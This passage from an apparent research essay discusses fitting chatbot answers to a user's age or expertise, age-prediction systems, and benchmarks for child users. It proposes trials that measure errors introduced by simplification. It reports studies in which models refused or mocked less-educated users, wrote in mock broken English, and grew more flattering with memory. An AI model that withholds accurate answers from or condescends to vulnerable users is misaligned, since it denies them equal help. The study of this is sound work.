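A history teacher could still supply some of the same material. A sheet with the author, publisher and date of *Der Giftpilz* would give a tutor the facts ChatGPT got wrong, and a list of common misconceptions about Rome could include the idea that the whole empire ended in 476. This works for questions the teacher expects. When a child at home asks a chatbot about something that isn't on the sheet, the model has no supplied answer, and nobody reads the reply before the child does.

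## Fitting answers to a user's age or expertise, and testing the result

Even when nobody reviews a reply before the child reads it, the chatbot can use words the child understands and suggest a check the child can do. For that, it needs some indication of who is asking.

The simplest way to find out a user's age is to ask for a date of birth, but a child who wants the adult version can type a false one. A school account is more reliable, because the school knows the pupil's year group and can pass it on without naming the pupil. Age is only a rough guide to what someone knows, though, since a 10-year-old may know more about Rome than a 50-year-old.

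A short diagnostic question is a more direct way to find out what a user already knows. Before explaining why leaves turn red, a chatbot could ask whether the user has heard of chlorophyll. Asher and colleagues similarly used a single fencing problem to identify adults with little prior knowledge. A chatbot can misjudge someone based on one question, and asking it delays the answer, but it requires no personal data, and users can easily correct a wrong impression.

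The system can also guess a user's age or expertise from the wording of a question. "Why do leafs go red" could come from a 7-year-old, an adult who is learning English or a botanist typing on a phone, so the guess will often be wrong.

### OpenAI's age prediction

Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported the launch of the best-known age-prediction system on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may look at the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. It also considers the user's stated age, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*, but can overrule a date of birth given at sign-up.

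Users whom the system classes as minors get ChatGPT for Teens, which has no adverts and reduces graphic violence, risky challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Teenagers get more reminders to take a break, and OpenAI has instructed the model not to call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. Parents can also set hours for Study Mode, in which the model asks guiding questions.

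None of these changes makes a factual answer more accurate or simplifies its vocabulary. With Study Mode off, a 14-year-old may well get the same explanation of photosynthesis as an adult, including any errors. No published test seems to have compared the accuracy of the teen and adult versions.

OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is imperfect, but its help page gives no error rates. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, users get the safer version when their age is uncertain. This should catch more minors, but it will also misclassify more adults. For example, if 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the system flags 80 of them along with 5 percent of the 900 adults, then 45 of the 125 flagged accounts (36 percent) belong to adults. Those adults lose little if the teen version only limits role-play, but they would lose more if it also gave them a children's account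 of the First World War.

The system also misses teenagers. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts, mentioning topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version. The accounts stayed classified as adult even after testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13, although one reply used the stated age, beginning "At 13, people can also be".

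A week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns of use, and paid testers may not log on at the same times as pupils. But the result shows that what the model infers from a conversation is separate from how OpenAI classifies the account. An explanation could therefore adapt to a child's age while the teen protections stay off.

Study Mode was easy to avoid, even on teen accounts. During the hours a parent had set for Study Mode, it offered a "Show me the answer" button 43 percent of the time, and pupils could leave the mode by deleting a prefix from their message.

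Age prediction also reduces privacy, because OpenAI has to analyse how people use their accounts, including adults for whom the teen version isn't intended. An adult misclassified as a teenager can regain the full version by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Verified users are exempt from age prediction, so people who want to avoid the monitoring may have to submit a passport. This loss of privacy may be reasonable for keeping children away from sexual role-play, but it is harder to justify for choosing how to explain photosynthesis, because the chatbot could just ask the user.

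Products also don't always use a user's age when they have it. Testers for Common Sense Media's *Google Search* set up accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. They found no meaningful difference in the AI answers, and when a tester mentioned going to class "still buzzed", one answer was written as if for a college student. The only difference from adult accounts that bears on accuracy was that teenagers were reminded more often that AI answers can be wrong.

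The tests included 278 history prompts. The facts in the answers were mostly accurate, according to The Star's *Google search AI poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to kids, report finds* (2026), but 43 percent of the questions got a different answer from one search to the next, and some answers left out women in science or Indigenous peoples. Google objected that the prompts were not typical and that it could not reproduce many of the results, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists*. Answers that change between searches are bound to be hard to reproduce, which weakens the second objection.

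### Worse answers for people with less schooling

The main reason to be wary of telling a model about its user comes from an experiment on models that are now old. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from science exams and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They preceded each question with a short biography of the supposed user, such as a neuroscientist from Boston, or a man from a Russian village who had little schooling and wrote imperfect English. As a control, they also asked every question without a biography.

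On the misconception questions, all three models did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native English speakers. The researchers also compared biographies that were nearly identical except for education. The table gives the share of science questions each model got right.

| Supposed user | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
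| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| American, little schooling | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, little schooling | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude did much worse for the Iranian with little schooling, while GPT-4 hardly changed, though with another set of biographies it lost 2 or 3 points for less educated users. Llama did worse with any biography than with none, and worse for the educated American than for the uneducated one, so the extra text seems a more likely cause than bias against people with little schooling.

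These figures count a refusal as a failure. Across the experiments, Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when it was given no biography. Some of its lost accuracy therefore came from withheld answers rather than false ones. One refusal sounded like an honest admission of doubt, ending "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you", but Claude answered the same question correctly for other users.

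Poole-Dayan and colleagues read through the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 percent of Claude's responses to less educated users. Some correct answers were also written in mock broken English, including one about the original colours of Greek and Roman statues.

The mock dialect suggests another explanation for some of the errors, which is that Claude may have been playing the part of the user instead of answering him. In one reply, it blamed its ignorance of amniotic eggs on its own country schooling. The biographies were caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and they came straight before the question, which may have encouraged the role-playing. None of the supposed users was a child, and an app that stores "age 9" as a separate setting might not have the same problem.

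The researchers suspect both biased training data and the human ratings that developers use to tune models. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, which would teach a model to give such answers to people who seem uneducated.

### Tests since then

No one seems to have repeated this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in January 2026, and MIT News' *Study* then presented it as research on leading AI models, but the results are from 2024.

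The closest newer test is KIDBench, from *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026). In it, 13 models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 500 questions. In one version, nothing suggested that a child was asking. In another, the wording suggested a child, for example by mentioning a school friend's drawing. In a third, the system's instructions told the model that it was answering a child aged 7 to 11.

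Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, suitable language and emotional support. Hints that the user was a child raised the average score by 0.89 points, and stating the age raised it by 1.67. But the share of answers with factual inaccuracies also rose, from 3.4 percent without hints to 7.6 percent with them, which a developer who looked only at the total score would have missed.

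Simplification may have caused some of the extra errors. The models may also have refused less often when a question appeared to come from a child, and so made more claims that could be wrong. Most of the questions were about topics such as bullying and health rather than school subjects, and Arif and colleagues had not calibrated the scoring model against experts. The result is a good reason to run the same comparison on history and science questions, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be there.

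Stored conversations can cause errors too. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, had small language models play learners and larger ones teach them 100 facts they did not know. When the teacher had access to a user's past conversations, the learners' answers were 10.5 percent less accurate on average. No people took part, and the teachers were open models from 2024. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that chatbots with memory become more flattering and bring up stored details even when they are irrelevant, which may explain the lower accuracy.

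*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that stored details about a user, such as age and occupation, also changed the reasoning of four models, even when the final answers looked plausible. The questions had no single right answer, so the changed reasoning was not necessarily worse.

### Three answers about red leaves

A developer can adapt an answer to the user by varying its vocabulary, length, examples, sources and suggested way of checking it. Every version should still be true and admit the same doubts. If an expert's version says that the reason for something is uncertain, a child's version shouldn't state one reason as fact. A developer may flag doubt sooner for a novice, but should never flag it later. A simpler version can leave out a doubt only if it also leaves out the claim that the doubt is about.

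Take the question of why leaves turn red in autumn. A nine-year-old could get this answer:

> A leaf is green in summer because it is full of a green colour called chlorophyll, which catches sunlight to help the tree make food. In autumn, the leaf breaks the green down. Some leaves then look yellow, because the yellow was there all summer, hidden by the green. But a red leaf makes most of its red in autumn. Scientists aren't sure why, but the red may work a bit like sunscreen. You could look for a red leaf that grew partly under another leaf. The shaded part is often still yellow or green.

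An adult novice could get this one:

> Leaves look green because of chlorophyll, the pigment that captures light for photosynthesis. In autumn, trees recover nitrogen and other nutrients from their leaves before dropping them, and the leaves break down their chlorophyll. This reveals yellow and orange pigments called carotenoids, which were there all summer. Most of the red comes from anthocyanins, which many species start making in autumn. Biologists disagree about why. The red may protect the leaf from strong light while the tree recovers nutrients, or it may put off insects. A useful search term for further reading is "leaf senescence", the ageing of leaves.

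And an expert could get this:

> Chlorophyll breakdown unmasks carotenoids, whereas senescing leaves make most of their anthocyanins de novo, particularly in high light and cool weather. The adaptive value of anthocyanins is unsettled. Hoch, Singsaas and McCown (2003) found that under stress, wild-type plants resorbed nitrogen better than anthocyanin-deficient mutants, which supports the photoprotection hypothesis. Hamilton and Brown (2001) proposed that bright colours signal a tree's defences to insects, and both explanations could be true.

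In all three versions, the leaf breaks down its chlorophyll, the yellow was already there, most of the red is new, and the reason for the red is uncertain. The child's version leaves out the insects but doesn't present sunscreen as the only explanation.

A shorter and very common answer is that the green in autumn leaves fades and reveals colours that were there all along. This is true of yellow but mostly false for red, so a later biology lesson would have to correct it. A child would probably like it better than the longer answer, so user ratings would not show the error.

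### What the benchmarks for child users measure

Most benchmarks for child users test whether a model avoids harm. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) measures whether models refuse unsafe or inappropriate requests. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) scores refusals of 200 adversarial prompts from 0 to 5, and *CAREBench* (2026) covers dangers such as grooming and emotional manipulation. A model could get a perfect score on all three and still make factual errors about history.

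*SproutBench* (2025) also scores educational value and suitability for a child's age. The highest-scoring model overall was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a small model from 2023, which narrowly beat the version ten times its size. The smaller model almost certainly contains less information about history and science, so the scores are probably a poor measure of accuracy.

Two other benchmarks partly cover accuracy. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) uses simulated children at four stages of development and includes misinformation among its nine dimensions of safety. KORA, a public benchmark with simulated children aged 7 to 17, grades each conversation for "epistemic humility", which covers both invented facts and honest uncertainty. GPT-5.2 does the grading by default, so a false statement could pass if GPT-5.2 makes the same mistake. Herlin's *We Tested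 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that the average model failed nearly half of KORA's safety scenarios, but that is not an error rate for schoolwork.

*EduAdapt* (Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed, 2025) measures accuracy most directly. The researchers had a language model write questions and answers from Wikipedia articles for American grades 1 to 12, and kept about 48,000. They told each tested model which grade it was answering. On multiple-choice questions, the small model SmolLM got 37 percent right for grades 1 and 2 but 73 percent for grades 9 to 12, while the larger Mistral-Small got 86 percent at both levels.

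Each grade had different questions, so we can't conclude that SmolLM gives young children worse answers because they are young. Some of the questions for the youngest group may also have been poor. Human reviewers rated a sample of them 7.7 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for the oldest group's questions. The benchmark covers nine science-related subjects but not history, and the researchers removed historical overviews from the articles.

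### Stage one: the same questions for different users

A better test would ask a model the same questions under several user profiles, where a profile is what the model is told or infers about the user. It could use 100 history questions, 100 science questions and six profiles: no information about the user, a nine-year-old, a 15-year-old, an adult with little schooling, an adult learning English, and an expert in the subject. Because answers vary, the test would ask each question three times under each profile, which gives 200 × 6 × 3 = 3,600 answers.

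Testers should state the user's profile plainly in the system's instructions, such as "The user is nine years old", so that the model has no dialect to imitate. In a separate run, they could leave out the profile and vary only the spelling and wording of the question. They should also test the finished product through its ordinary interface, as KORA does for consumer apps, since an app may add its own instructions or ignore the user's age.

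They would then score three things.

- Errors. Experts list the factual claims in each answer and mark the false ones. They should report errors per answer and per claim, because the child's answers will be shorter.
- Flagged doubt. For each profile, they record the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that the model flagged as uncertain. A good model flags many more of the wrong ones.
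- Distortion by simplification. Before the test, experts write down the points that matter for each question, such as the four about leaves. They mark each point as kept, left out, overstated or reversed.

Research on simplified science texts can help with the last score. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (2025) lists types of error, including contradicting the source, adding false information and being too specific. According to *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025), whether a missing fact counts as an error depends on the purpose of the simplification, so the experts should choose the important points in advance. Automatic scores are no substitute, because they don't adequately measure whether the simplified text keeps the facts, according to *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification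 of Scientific Summaries* (2026).

The markers could tell from the style which answer was for a child, and might be more lenient with it. To prevent this, someone else should first rewrite the claims in neutral language. Marking 3,600 answers at five minutes each takes 300 hours. Experts could instead mark a random 600 in 50 hours and have a model mark the rest, as long as they publish how often the model agreed with them.

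The analysis should count both answers that change from right to wrong and answers that change from wrong to right. Sun and colleagues define an error due to personalisation as an answer that is wrong with the user's history and right without it. But some answers change by chance, so this count would be above zero even if the history made no difference. Suppose 24 of the 200 answers change from right to wrong under the nine-year-old's profile, and six change from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 9 percentage points, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 700 tests. A split of 14 to 12 would give no reason to blame the profile.

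Each question should also have a follow-up in which the user suggests a plausible mistake, such as the idea that the red was in the leaf all summer. In KIDBench's five-turn conversations, many models' answers got worse as a simulated child kept asking questions. Stating the child's age raised the scores but did not clearly slow the decline.

### Stage two: a trial with learners

A model that passes the first stage may still teach badly, so the second stage needs people. Simulated pupils are cheaper, but they answer too many questions correctly. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared them with real students, who answered 68.7 percent of questions correctly. The researchers told the model to get only about two thirds right, and separately changed some of its correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched. Neither method reproduced how the real students answered.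 Simulated pupils could help find faults in the trial's software, but they could not show what children believe.

A trial could compare ordinary answers with answers fitted to the learner, which would use simpler words, be a suitable length and include a way for the learner to check them. Both versions would contain the same 12 statements about an unfamiliar subject, with the same expressions of doubt. One statement would be deliberately false. Researchers should prepare six errors and give each to a sixth of the learners, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually convincing mistake.

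Learners would first take a short test of prior knowledge, which the researchers would use to balance the groups. In a study by Yi and colleagues, prior knowledge and the ranking of a student's university were the most consistent predictors of exam scores, so an imbalance in prior knowledge could easily hide the effect of the answers. After the lesson, learners would take a test without the chatbot. It should ask separately what the chatbot told them and what they think is true. It should also cover the 11 true statements, because a version that made learners doubt everything would do well if the test covered only the planted error.

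A delayed test would follow four weeks later. Adults could agree beforehand to wait until then for corrections, which would show how long an uncorrected error lasts. Children should get the correction on the first day. Their delayed test would show how well they remember the true statements and whether the error comes back, as it did for some students in the film experiments. Everyone should get the corrections again after the last test.

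How many learners are needed depends on the size of the difference that the researchers want to detect. Suppose that 60 percent of learners believe the planted error after ordinary answers, and that fitted answers would cut this to 45 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

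With *p*₁ = 0.60 and *p*₂ = 0.45, this is 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 people in each group and 340 in total. If 15 percent miss the delayed test, the trial has to start with 400. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many.

A trial in schools has to be larger still. Children in the same class talk to each other, so the researchers should assign whole classes to one version. But children in the same class also tend to resemble each other, so each extra child adds less information. With classes of 25, and 5 percent of the variation lying between classes, the trial needs

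1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2

times as many children. That makes 748, or 880 after allowing for the same absences, which is about 36 classes. The Estonian experiment had 36 students. A single school could not run such a trial, but a large developer with a product in schools could do so without much trouble.

### Safeguards for the children

Deliberately teaching children one harmless error and correcting it the same day probably adds little to the risk they already face from ordinary chatbots, which make errors by accident and usually don't correct them. But children may trust a researcher or teacher more than a chatbot, and an error planted with the school's approval could damage that trust. The researchers should therefore run the trial with adults first, and test children only on questions that the adult results can't answer.

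An independent ethics committee should approve the trial, parents should consent, and children should be able to refuse or stop without losing marks. The planted errors can be about topics such as leaf colour, but should never concern health, safety, exam material, or the history of atrocities and their victims.

Before the lesson, the researchers should tell the children that something in it may be wrong and that they will find out what at the end. The warning will make some children more careful than usual, so the trial will probably understate how many errors children believe in ordinary use. But both groups would hear the same warning, so comparing them would still be fair.

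The correction should name the false statement, give the right one and explain the difference. Each child should then answer the question again. Parents and teachers should get the same correction in writing. The researchers need only a code, a year group and the test answers for each child, and they should delete the conversations after checking the results. They should try the correction on a few children before the main trial. If any still give the false answer a week later, the researchers should correct it with them individually and improve the correction before planting an error in anyone else's lesson.
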